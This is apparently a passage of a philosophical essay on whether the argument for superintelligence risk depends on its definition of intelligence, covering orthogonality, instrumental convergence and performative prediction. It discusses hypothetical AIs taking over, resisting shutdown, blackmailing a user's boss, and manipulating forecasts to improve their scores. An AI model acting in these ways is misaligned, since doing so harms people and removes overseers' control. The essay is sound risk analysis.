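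The definition does not include (c). A machine devoted to human welfare would count as a superintelligence if it were good enough at promoting that welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares say that there should in principle be ways to make an AI steer where we want, though they think this is hard in practice. If their definition included bad aims, this claim would contradict it.

Premise (d) is harder to separate from the definition because winning a conflict is itself a steering problem, and a superintelligence is by definition better than any one human at almost all steering problems. But in a conflict it would face many humans, who already have most of the money and weapons. A grandmaster who is better at chess than anyone in her town can still lose to a neighbour if she starts without her queen and both rooks. Whether a superintelligence could overcome such disadvantages is an empirical question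 that the definition doesn't settle.

Chilson's own example also shows that the definition doesn't contain the conclusion. He says that markets meet the book's definition, because they predict scarcity and steer resources, and that they have brought prosperity and no catastrophe. If the definition made everything that predicts and steers dangerous, he couldn't call markets harmless without contradicting himself.

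He may mean that the definition must be wrong because it implies that markets are dangerous, and they aren't. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't draw that implication. Their own examples include the stock market and Stockfish, and they aren't afraid of either.

So the danger isn't a tautology. Someone could accept every word of the definition, deny (c), and not contradict herself.

### A stronger version of the charge

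Chilson's charge becomes much stronger if we take it to be about evidence. When one word covers both (a) and (b), it is easy to collect evidence for (a) and think that you also have evidence for (b). The reasoning might go like this:

1. Language models predict text better every year.
2. So they are becoming more intelligent.
3. Intelligence is prediction and steering.
4. So they are becoming better at steering.

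The argument is like defining "athletic" as strong and fast, watching a woman lift heavier weights every year, and concluding that she must be getting faster. She might be, but someone would have to time her to find out. Without the word "intelligent", the argument is only that language models are getting better at steering because they are getting better at predicting text, which clearly needs support.

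Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue this crudely, but some of their writing makes it easy to build the conclusion into the definition. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, they warn that making an AI "more generically capable" will improve its predictions without correcting its aim. This is a sensible warning about where an AI might steer, but here they assume that an AI becoming more generically capable is steering somewhere.

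"Generically capable" is nearly a synonym for "intelligent", so we should ban it too and ask what the AI is capable of. It is reasonable to assume some steering if developers are training the AI to finish long tasks, but if they are only training it to forecast rain, it isn't clear what the steering would be.

Evidence from humans is also hard to use here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in another of the online resources that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. This is a good reason to think humans have an important ability that chimpanzees lack. But a chemist who wins a Nobel Prize has usually both made good predictions and steered a research project past years of obstacles. Since humans have both abilities, we can't learn from the prizes whether a machine could have one without the other.

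The authors reply with a bridging premise. They say that superhumanly good prediction takes planning, and that even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, is a kind of steering. If they are right, better prediction is evidence of better steering. If they are wrong, they need to support (b) entirely from other facts, such as how developers train AI systems to get results. In either case, the definition can't support (b). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have a related worry, that the case for risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

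### "Words are just words"

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to disputes about their definition by saying that "Words are just words." They ask only that readers take "artificial intelligence" in the book to mean "artificial prediction and steering". In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they describe their subject more broadly as everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's power to move a crowd to tears. On this view, the definition is a label for the machines the book is about.

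This is a good answer to anyone who says the definition is wrong, because a stipulative definition can't be wrong. It also answers Chilson's example of the economist who understands markets without directing them. The book isn't about machines that understand everything and do nothing, so the possibility of such machines doesn't refute it.

But the reply leaves Yudkowsky and Soares with more to prove. If someone defines a dragon as a huge flying reptile that breathes fire, we should agree that dragons would endanger thatched roofs. But before anyone with a thatched roof worries, we would want to know whether there are going to be any dragons. If "superintelligence" is just a label for machines that are superb at both predicting and steering, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that somebody is likely to build such machines. Progress in other things that people call AI helps their case only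 if it leads to those machines.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a conditional, which can be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence, just as it is true that dragons would burn down thatched cottages if they existed. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to sign a treaty, and it would be strange to ban superintelligence without some reason to expect it.

MIRI notes in *The Problem* that the leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a human can, from solving hard problems in theoretical physics to deftly navigating social environments. It is hard to see how an AI could do the latter without steering. The companies may not succeed, but steering is part of what they are trying to build, however we define intelligence.

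Other parts of the burden are about how quickly AI could improve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the case for AI improving itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person relies on undersupported assumptions about growth. He criticizes defences of that case, including one by Chalmers. If Thorstad is right, the case needs more evidence, and deleting a word won't fix it.

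Chilson concedes part of the authors' case. He says tech companies are now using language models to build "agentic" AI, with parts that set goals, make plans and carry them out. He isn't worried, because he thinks engineers craft these parts with traditional techniques they can interpret, and that only the predicting part is grown. The difference between crafted and grown parts matters for (c), because it is much easier to choose the goals of something you wrote yourself.

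So one of his real disagreements with the book is about whether the steering in AI systems is grown or crafted, and he can state it without mentioning intelligence. We can check his claim, though his division looks doubtful now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, since nobody writes the resulting weights by hand.

The word "want" needs the same check. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish "wants" to win at chess is "between you and your dictionary". A critic in The Hinternet objects that this dodges the issue, because whether an AI is conscious or really wants things affects what we should predict.

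The authors seem to be right about Stockfish. People who disagree about whether it wants to win still expect it to play the same moves, so their dispute is verbal. A future AI could be different. If one person thinks that only a conscious machine would resist being switched off, and another thinks that an unconscious machine would too, they disagree about what will happen, and a definition can't settle that.

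### Two people who don't fit the charge

If fear of superintelligence depended only on how people define intelligence, we would expect people who include goals in their definition to be worried and people who leave them out to be unworried. But Steven Pinker includes goals and is unworried, while Yoshua Bengio leaves them out and is worried.

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker defines intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." He thinks any definition has to specify the goal, because the same basketball strategy can be intelligent if you are trying to win and stupid if you are trying to lose. His definition gives goals at least as large a role as the book's does.

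Pinker draws the opposite conclusion from it. He says that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so they have to come from outside the system, and that no physical system can know all the laws of its world. He infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that we will therefore get "just better and better gadgets" rather than an omnipotent superintelligence or an existential threat.

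The dangers he does accept come from particular gadgets. A system designed to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, for example, and people may misuse a system designed to fool others. He expects each danger to need its own mix of policies and patches, just as falls, fires and drownings do.

Pinker relies on his definition more than Yudkowsky and Soares rely on theirs. If we replace the word "intelligence" with his definition, his argument is that using information to attain a goal requires a goal, so no single system will be very good at attaining many different goals. This doesn't follow, since the same person can coach a basketball team, cook dinner and do her taxes, although these have different goals and rules.

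Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about humans in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Humans have gone faster and deeper in machines they designed, although evolution didn't select their ancestors for high-speed flight or deep diving.

Pinker's word "omnipotent" also overstates what the book's argument requires. The argument only requires a machine much better than people at almost everything, which could still have many limits.

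Aaronson replied by imagining an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. At that speed, ten years of thought would take less than four days. Aaronson says that if you gave it the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and that there are so many possible scientific theories that searching them a thousand times faster would barely help. Aaronson replied that this AI would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the search as well as the extra speed. Aaronson seems to be right, though Pinker also makes a good point that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

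Aaronson said the AIs in his example would be limited in their ability to manipulate the physical world and wouldn't optimize arbitrary goals, but would still deserve the name "superintelligences". So he could accept that superintelligence is possible and leave (b), (c) and (d) open.

Pinker's forecast has held up poorly since 2022. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could spoof one. The same general-purpose models now do both, and they also produce original mathematical proofs, which Aaronson had listed among the things to watch for. But Pinker could give up his forecast about gadgets and still say, without contradiction, that people will choose the goals they build into AI, which would be a reason to reject (c).

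Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, separates intelligence from goals and has proposed building AI that understands the world without acting in it, but he still thinks AI agents could be catastrophic.

| | Sees a catastrophic risk | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Includes goals or steering in intelligence | Yudkowsky and Soares | Pinker (in 2022) |
| Separates intelligence from goals or acting | Bengio | Chilson |

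Four people are too few to show how common each view is, but one person who holds Pinker's combination of views without contradicting himself is enough to show that including goals in the definition doesn't commit anyone to believing in the danger. Similarly, Bengio's combination shows that taking goals out of the definition doesn't remove the danger. Even if Chilson persuaded everyone to use "intelligence" to mean only understanding, he would still have to persuade Bengio that companies won't build dangerous agents.

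## Checking whether the word keeps one meaning throughout the argument

An argument that isn't circular can still fail because a word changes its meaning partway through. Suppose someone reasons like this:

1. Doctors can prescribe antibiotics.
2. My neighbour is a doctor.
3. So my neighbour can prescribe antibiotics.

The neighbour is a doctor because she has a PhD in medieval history. Each premise is true and well supported in the sense that comes to mind when you read it, but the premises are about different kinds of doctor, and the conclusion is false. This mistake is called equivocation, and unlike a circular argument, it doesn't assume its conclusion.

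To detect equivocation, we fix one sense of the word and reread every premise with that sense. The second premise is false if "doctor" means a physician, and the first is false if it means anyone with a doctorate. No single sense makes both premises true, so the argument fails. If one did, the argument would still hold, even if its author had used the word loosely.

### General and instrumental intelligence

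Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk fails this test. They reconstruct it, mainly from Bostrom's work, as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

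Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, a broad set of cognitive abilities at or above the human level. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest", and it is easy to see how we might lose control of that. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to whatever goal a system has. Müller and Cannon accept both premises when "intelligence" has a different sense in each, but then the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

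They first try to repair the argument by using general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals. A man whose parents brought him up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend his life, and stop. A machine that exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon see four ways to resist this:

- Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals.
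- They are able to, but they wouldn't.
- They would reflect, but they would never revise their goals.
- They would revise their goals, but they wouldn't act on the new ones.

They reject all four, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

The other way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. AlphaGo already plays the board game Go better than any human, but it isn't dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagines a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it could win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans in the way. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is a threat only because it can reason about the world outside the game.

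They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine would have to think like the general to threaten humanity, and they ask why a machine that can widen its view that far wouldn't also consider whether its goal was worth having.

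To show how odd this would be, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go player. It can supposedly think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, that "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They find the line between the thoughts it can and can't have arbitrary.

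They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but they don't conclude that AI is safe. They say purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge that their own assessment of the argument could be wrong.

### Thinking a thought and accepting it

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

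He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever we can do. He thinks it sometimes would, though he doesn't know how often. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because in AI research a system's goals are what it acts to achieve. He disagrees about whether it would revise its final goals.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips evaluates whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't switched yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It picks whichever goal will lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

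Häggström gives an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that obeying will yield more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. So it can change its final goal using only instrumental reasoning.

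The general in Müller and Cannon's own example fits this account rather well. She is flexible about how to reach her goal, giving up a battle to win the war, but she never asks whether her side ought to win.

Häggström then finds an ambiguity in the idea that only some thoughts are "accessible" to the Go player. "Accessible" could mean that the machine can consider a thought, or that it can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider anything we can. But a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström thinks "Killing all humans has negative utility" is also false if "utility" means Go games won, as it would to this machine, so the machine can consider the sentence and still reject it.

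This answers the objection that the line is arbitrary. But the answer works only if the machine has one fixed goal that gives words like "better" their meaning, and people don't seem to have such a goal. Someone torn between her career and her children, for example, has no single measure for choosing between them.

When readers raised similar objections online, the two philosophers agreed that they had taken the first premise to mean that superintelligence would definitely escape control, and that the argument may not need a premise that strong. They also admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything. But they maintained that only a fairly general intelligence could threaten humanity, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality. On their reading, the orthogonality thesis implies that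 an agent can't consider whether a world with less pain is better.

That reading seems mistaken. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence, and it doesn't limit what an agent can think about. A tobacco executive can understand that smoking kills people and still try to sell more cigarettes.

### If there are moral facts

Häggström admits that his reply could fail if three controversial claims about morality are all true:

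- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip maker will discover that it ought to do something else, and will do it. Häggström concedes "a bit of circularity" in his answer to people who expect this. His answer assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which would be false for most goals if the Tall Order held.

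Häggström doubts the Tall Order but can't rule it out, so he says that it lowers the risk without bringing it to zero, and that the conclusion that AI poses *a* risk still stands. This is a fair reply to Müller and Cannon, whose reconstruction has that conclusion. It gives much less support to the claim that everyone will die. Someone who thought the Tall Order was 90% likely could agree with Häggström and still think Yudkowsky and Soares were far too confident.

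Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe. If creating as much pleasure as possible is objectively right, it might have strong moral reasons to turn our atoms into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues against the third claim in the Tall Order. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), he reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation or reason to do it. Together, the two views may seem to imply that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

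Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism. A professor might write excellent ethics papers and give sound moral advice, but feel no pull to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist can say only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

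### Fodor's three conceptions

James Fodor has made a broader complaint about *Superintelligence*. He thinks Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three ways:

- being able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do
- a single quantity of general mental effectiveness, rather like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning

Bostrom argues that a machine better than us at every cognitive task would be better at designing AI, which uses the first sense of "intelligence". He then argues that the machine's intelligence could grow exponentially. Fodor says this needs the second sense, because only a quantity can have a growth rate. Bostrom's next claim, that the machine would go on to master hacking, persuasion and scientific research, uses the first sense again. His claim that it could keep an absurd goal throughout relies on the third. Fodor thinks no single sense makes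 all of these steps plausible.

He has a point about growth. If intelligence is a long list of separate skills, it isn't obvious what an equation for its growth would describe. But a machine could improve at many skills at once even if no single number measured them all, just as a school can get better at mathematics, music and football in the same year. The four-premise version of the case for risk also includes no claim about how fast AI will improve.

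Fodor's point about goals is the same as Müller and Cannon's. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent able to ponder moral dilemmas, write poetry and examine its own desires would still think that it had reason only to make paperclips. He may be right about any agent that resembles us, but he infers what the agent would care about from what it could do. That inference needs its own defence, since plenty of highly cultured people have had terrible aims.

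Part of this dispute is about words. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reserves "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and uses "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon would count both as general intelligence. Without using either word, the two sides can still disagree about whether a machine capable of overpowering us would question a harmful goal and give it up.

### Whether intelligence can exist without values

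In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that it is a mistake to separate intelligence from values, at least for agents that have to cope with the real world.

Heylighen starts from the number of things an agent could think about. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each turn, and he takes a game to last about 60 turns. That gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. No computer could check them all, and life outside chess is much less orderly. So an agent needs a way to select what to ignore. Heylighen thinks values do this in animals. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry at once, without calculating the chance that it is poisonous.

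He thinks language models absorbed human values along with knowledge when they learned to predict human text. If you ask one to design a system to maximize paperclip production, it won't suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible way to continue the text.

Heylighen's argument attacks the orthogonality thesis more directly than the others do. Dung says a critic must show that certain problem-solving abilities require specific final goals to undermine the thesis, and Heylighen tries to do roughly that.

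But his argument shows at most that an intelligent agent needs some values, not that it needs good ones. Stockfish can't examine every possible game either, so it concentrates on promising moves, meaning those likely to lead to checkmate. A burglar can be very good at judging what is relevant in a house, even though his goal is to steal from it.

Heylighen also says that a paperclip maximizer could never eliminate every possible obstacle, because the obstacles, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds, are endless. This is true, but human conquerors have succeeded without identifying every obstacle.

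Heylighen's account of language models relies mostly on imitation and on training with human feedback. Developers also train models to get results, which can reinforce steps that would have appalled the people who wrote the training text. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI that, trying to save a user's job, might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails to prevent this, but if a model needs guardrails against blackmail, it hasn't picked up all the values it needs from human writing.

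He also thinks AI agents that can copy themselves and evolve could develop values that conflict with ours. Such agents would be intelligent and have bad goals, and the case for risk requires only that this combination is possible.

Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about likelihood. If AI systems learn from what people write, they may be more likely to end up with humane goals than a machine with randomly chosen goals.

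### What "can" means

The term "orthogonality thesis" should also keep one meaning throughout the argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that people who worry about AI shift between different claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent AI with bad goals is possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of getting such an AI. The strongest is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so aligning AI is extremely unlikely to work. Someone can easily defend the first claim and then argue as though they had defended the third.

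Careful statements of the thesis make only the first claim. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says only that "the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips" and that it also contains nice AIs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes an even more cautious claim, that even great skill at working out the means to an end does not ensure that an AI will have any particular final goal.

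Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this shift. In *Orthogonality*, an online resource for their book, they use the thesis only to answer people who think a smart machine would find a pointless goal stupid and choose a better one. They argue separately that bad goals are likely.

### Does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* escape?

Müller and Cannon were writing four years before the book came out, and their main target was Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Soares give a single definition of intelligence, so we can fix it as prediction and steering and reread their four premises:

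- *Some AI systems will predict the world better than people do.* This uses the prediction half of the definition.
- *They will steer towards outcomes.* This uses the steering half.
- *Those outcomes will not be ours.* The definition allows this because, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains in its online resources, skill at steering leaves the destination open.
- *They will prevail against people who resist.* This again uses skill at steering. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another of the resources, points out that we can't predict Stockfish's moves against us, but we can easily predict who will win.

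None of these requires a second sense of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon could reply that anything good at almost every steering problem must also be good at judging which goals are worth having. But the book's definition doesn't count that judgment as a steering problem, since nobody can say how well a system has steered until they know where it was trying to go. Bostrom's definition is more open to this reply, because it covers "virtually all domains of interest", and ethics is surely one of them.

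Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a superintelligence would understand ethics. *Orthogonality* describes an AI that wants to make tiny titanium cubes. It could ace a written exam on ethics, but it would still choose its actions by what produces the most cubes. They ask us to imagine a person who has to sell such cubes to feed her family. She wouldn't give up just because she found them boring, and they think another mind could pursue cubes just as steadily for their own sake.

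The argument also doesn't require an AI with a single goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* predicts that an AI will have a jumble of strange drives and may change them as it reflects, but will fix only what it already counts as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and may well become more dangerous. The paper also argues that reflection could remove good traits. For example, an AI that started out with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

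This is a better answer than Häggström's to the worry about people who are torn between goals, but it depends on a claim about machines. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs by default lack all the human motivational machinery, so reflection has no particular tendency to make them kind. Heylighen thinks language models have absorbed many human values. If he is even partly right, an AI that reflected on its mix of drives might sometimes settle on the humane ones. We can't determine which view is right by defining intelligence.

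It is harder to keep one meaning for "steer" than for "intelligence", because "steer" refers to a skill in the definition and a tendency in the second premise. If it means a skill throughout, the second premise means only that these systems could steer if someone directed them to, and it no longer follows that they will steer toward any outcome. If it means a tendency throughout, showing that an AI is highly skilled isn't enough to show that it is intelligent in the required sense.

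Yudkowsky and Soares don't equivocate, because they argue separately that training an AI to succeed at long, difficult tasks produces both the skill and the tendency. Their case depends on that argument, since without it they would be relying on the word alone to get from one to the other.

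## Deciding whether very good prediction requires steering

Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that a machine that predicts superbly will also steer. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman prediction itself requires steering, so nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that "only predicts and doesn't steer".

Suppose a physicist wants to predict something that current theories don't cover. She may need a new theory, which may require her to design an experiment, build the apparatus and look at the results. If she realizes halfway through that she needs stronger magnets, she has to change her plans and find some. Yudkowsky and Soares count all of this as steering. They also count her thinking, because she has to decide what to think about, in what order, and with which mental tools.

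In *Reason*, Chilson replies with his example of the economist, who predicts without steering. He also says the argument from experiments shows only that systems that can't act can't make some predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, he says, but it still won't control the weather.

### Four things that people call steering

These replies and the original argument mostly address different points. The economist doesn't direct markets, but she chose which data to collect and which theories to try, so Yudkowsky and Soares can say that she steered her way to her understanding. Chilson can say that the physicist is no more alarming than the economist, because getting some magnets is a long way from taking over the world.

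It helps to separate four activities, which a weather forecaster can illustrate:

- *Choosing computations* is deciding what to calculate next. Her program might use a finer grid around a storm and a coarser one over a calm sea.
- *Choosing questions* is deciding what information to ask for. She might request a balloon reading from a particular spot in the Atlantic.
- *Intervening to learn* is changing something to see what happens. She might seed one cloud with silver iodide, leave a similar cloud alone, and see which one rains.
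- *Controlling outcomes* is changing something because you want the result. She might seed every cloud in the county to save the harvest.

The case for superintelligence risk depends on the last of these. If very good prediction requires only the others, the bridging premise is true in a sense that doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion.

Very good prediction almost certainly requires choosing which calculations are worth running, because no computer can run them all. A weather program might, for example, use a finer grid around a storm. That choice can make the forecast more accurate, which is how the program's success is measured, but it doesn't change the storm.

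Yudkowsky and Soares respond that real AI systems don't have cleanly separated modules for prediction and steering. A machine that can internally plan a long and original line of research probably has much of the skill it would need to plan a bank robbery. This seems right to me about the machine's abilities, but it gives us no reason to think the machine is disposed to rob banks.

 

Choosing which computations to run can also lead to steering, because more computations need more computers. If getting more computers is one of the options a system considers, it has started to control outcomes. Whether it has that option depends on what actions are available to it and how its developers built it, and requiring accurate predictions doesn't determine either.

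### Why watching is sometimes not enough

The argument from experiments is strongest when no amount of observation can answer the question. Suppose a forecaster has the health records of a million people with colds, half of whom took a certain pill. Within a week, 80% of those who took it had recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. She has to estimate how likely it is that the pill works.

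Two explanations fit these records:

- The pill works, and raises everyone's chance of recovery from 40% to 80%.
- The pill does nothing. Half the population is robust and half is frail. Robust people have an 80% chance of recovering and frail people have a 40% chance, with or without the pill, and it is the robust people who buy it.

Both explanations predict exactly the same records:

| | Recovered | Didn't recover |
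|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40% of everyone | 10% of everyone |
| Didn't take it | 20% of everyone | 30% of everyone |

Each new record is therefore equally likely under both explanations. If the forecaster started at 50%, she will still be at 50% after a billion more records. Her log score will be −0.69 whichever explanation is true, and a faster computer won't improve it.

Now suppose someone takes twenty people with colds and gives the pill to ten of them, chosen at random. If the pill works, we would expect about eight recoveries in the pill group and four in the other. If it does nothing, we would expect about six in each, because both groups now contain a mix of robust and frail people.

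If eight people recover in one group and four in the other, the forecaster should raise her probability that the pill works from 50% to about 85%, because this result is about 5.6 times as likely if the pill works as if it doesn't. If the pill does work, her score improves from −0.69 to −0.16. With a hundred people in each group and the same proportions recovering, the odds that the pill works would be about 30 million to one.

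Yudkowsky and Soares are right that some predictions depend on experiments, but the forecaster's score would be the same whoever ran the trial. A hospital could run it and send her the results, or she could read about a trial finished ten years ago. An accident can also provide the evidence. If a fire at the factory leaves the shops without pills for a month, robust people will have to go without, and she can see whether they recover less often.

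Somebody has to intervene by running the trial, but it doesn't have to be the forecaster. She might still need to choose a question, though, by saying which trial would be most useful.

However, Chilson accepts that a system that can't run experiments will be less accurate, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason to let their systems run them. If a predictor needs the results of a million small experiments, a company that waits for people to do them by hand will fall behind one that connects its predictor to a robotic laboratory. Competition therefore gives us a reason to expect predictors that intervene, but it doesn't show that prediction and intervention are inseparable.

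Even if the predictor runs the trial itself, intervening to learn isn't the same as controlling outcomes, and in one respect it is the opposite. A randomized trial works because the experimenter gives up control over who gets the pill. If she gave it to the patients she most wanted to help, she couldn't tell whether the pill or some other difference between the patients caused the results.

But she does have to control other things, because she needs patients who stay in the trial, a supply of pills, and a laboratory that stays open until the end. An AI determined to finish a ten-year experiment would have a reason to stop people from switching it off in year three. This is instrumental convergence again, with an accurate answer as the final goal, and it is the best support the argument from experiments gives to the case for risk. It applies to a system that pursues accuracy over a long period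 by whatever means are available, but not to one that answers each question using the data it has been given, because that system would have no experiment to protect.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that only publishes forecasts can affect the world, because people read them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts, and quotes a 1956 paper that made the assumption explicit.

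In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drop that assumption. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Traffic forecasts are another of their examples, which is awkward for Chilson because he says that Google Maps can't clear the traffic. But if it predicts a jam on the bridge and enough drivers take the tunnel instead, the jam may not happen.

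Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is above 50%, they panic and the chance is 95%.

In this case, forecasts of 5% and 95% are both perfectly accurate, and each gets an average log score of −0.20. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other, but the one she publishes will probably determine whether the bank survives. The choice must depend on something other than accuracy, such as the order in which a program tries possible answers.

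So a system can control an outcome without having a goal for it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that prediction and steering are hard to separate. But it doesn't show that the system would work persistently towards some end, since the program that happened to try 95% first may try 5% first next week.

A system that cares about its score can do something worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank where the depositors' reaction is more gradual. If the published forecast is p, the chance of a run is:

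p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero and the forecast comes out exactly right. We can use the formula to work out how other forecasts would score:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

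The 60% forecast is as accurate as the 10% and 90% forecasts, but it scores much worse because the log score gives the most points to people who are confident and right. A forecast of about 97% scores best. It exaggerates the real chance, which is about 94%, but it frightens more depositors and so makes the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster who cared only about her score would publish it and probably ruin the bank, even if she had no wish to harm it.

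This happens with other formulas too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an honest one. Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that the usual scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

The result depends on how the forecaster chooses her forecast. Suppose that instead of looking for the best score, she publishes a forecast, sees how often runs happen, publishes that figure next time, and repeats the process. Her forecasts will drift down to 10% if she starts at 50%, and up to 90% if she starts at 70%. Either way she ends up with an honest forecast without ever considering how her forecasts affect the bank. This is roughly what happens when developers keep retraining a model on the latest data. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several methods of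 this kind lead to forecasts that are honest or nearly so.

*Performative Prediction*, a review of this research by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes between learning and steering when predictions affect people. A forecaster can do well by learning what people are like or by steering them to be more predictable. The review also discusses "performative power", a measure of how much a platform can steer its users through its predictions. This power may range from none, for a forecast nobody sees, to a great deal, for one that a billion people check before leaving the house.

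*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives reason to doubt that we can spot steering by checking a forecaster's record. It shows how to find predictors that shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. In the first bank example, a newspaper that published 95% before every run would look like an excellent forecaster.

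Better scoring rules can partly help. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as you like, but they also show that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes. Honesty also isn't enough to save the first bank, because forecasts of 5% and 95% are both honest.

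People make some forecasts to influence what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a condition so that doctors can prevent it. If the doctors succeed, the prediction is wrong, so a system rewarded only for accuracy would get more reward if they failed.

A predictor can seek control over outcomes in this way only if people act on its forecasts and it chooses those forecasts partly for their effects. Pretraining doesn't reward a language model for choosing predictions this way, because the text already exists when the model predicts the next token, so its prediction can't change that token.

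### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

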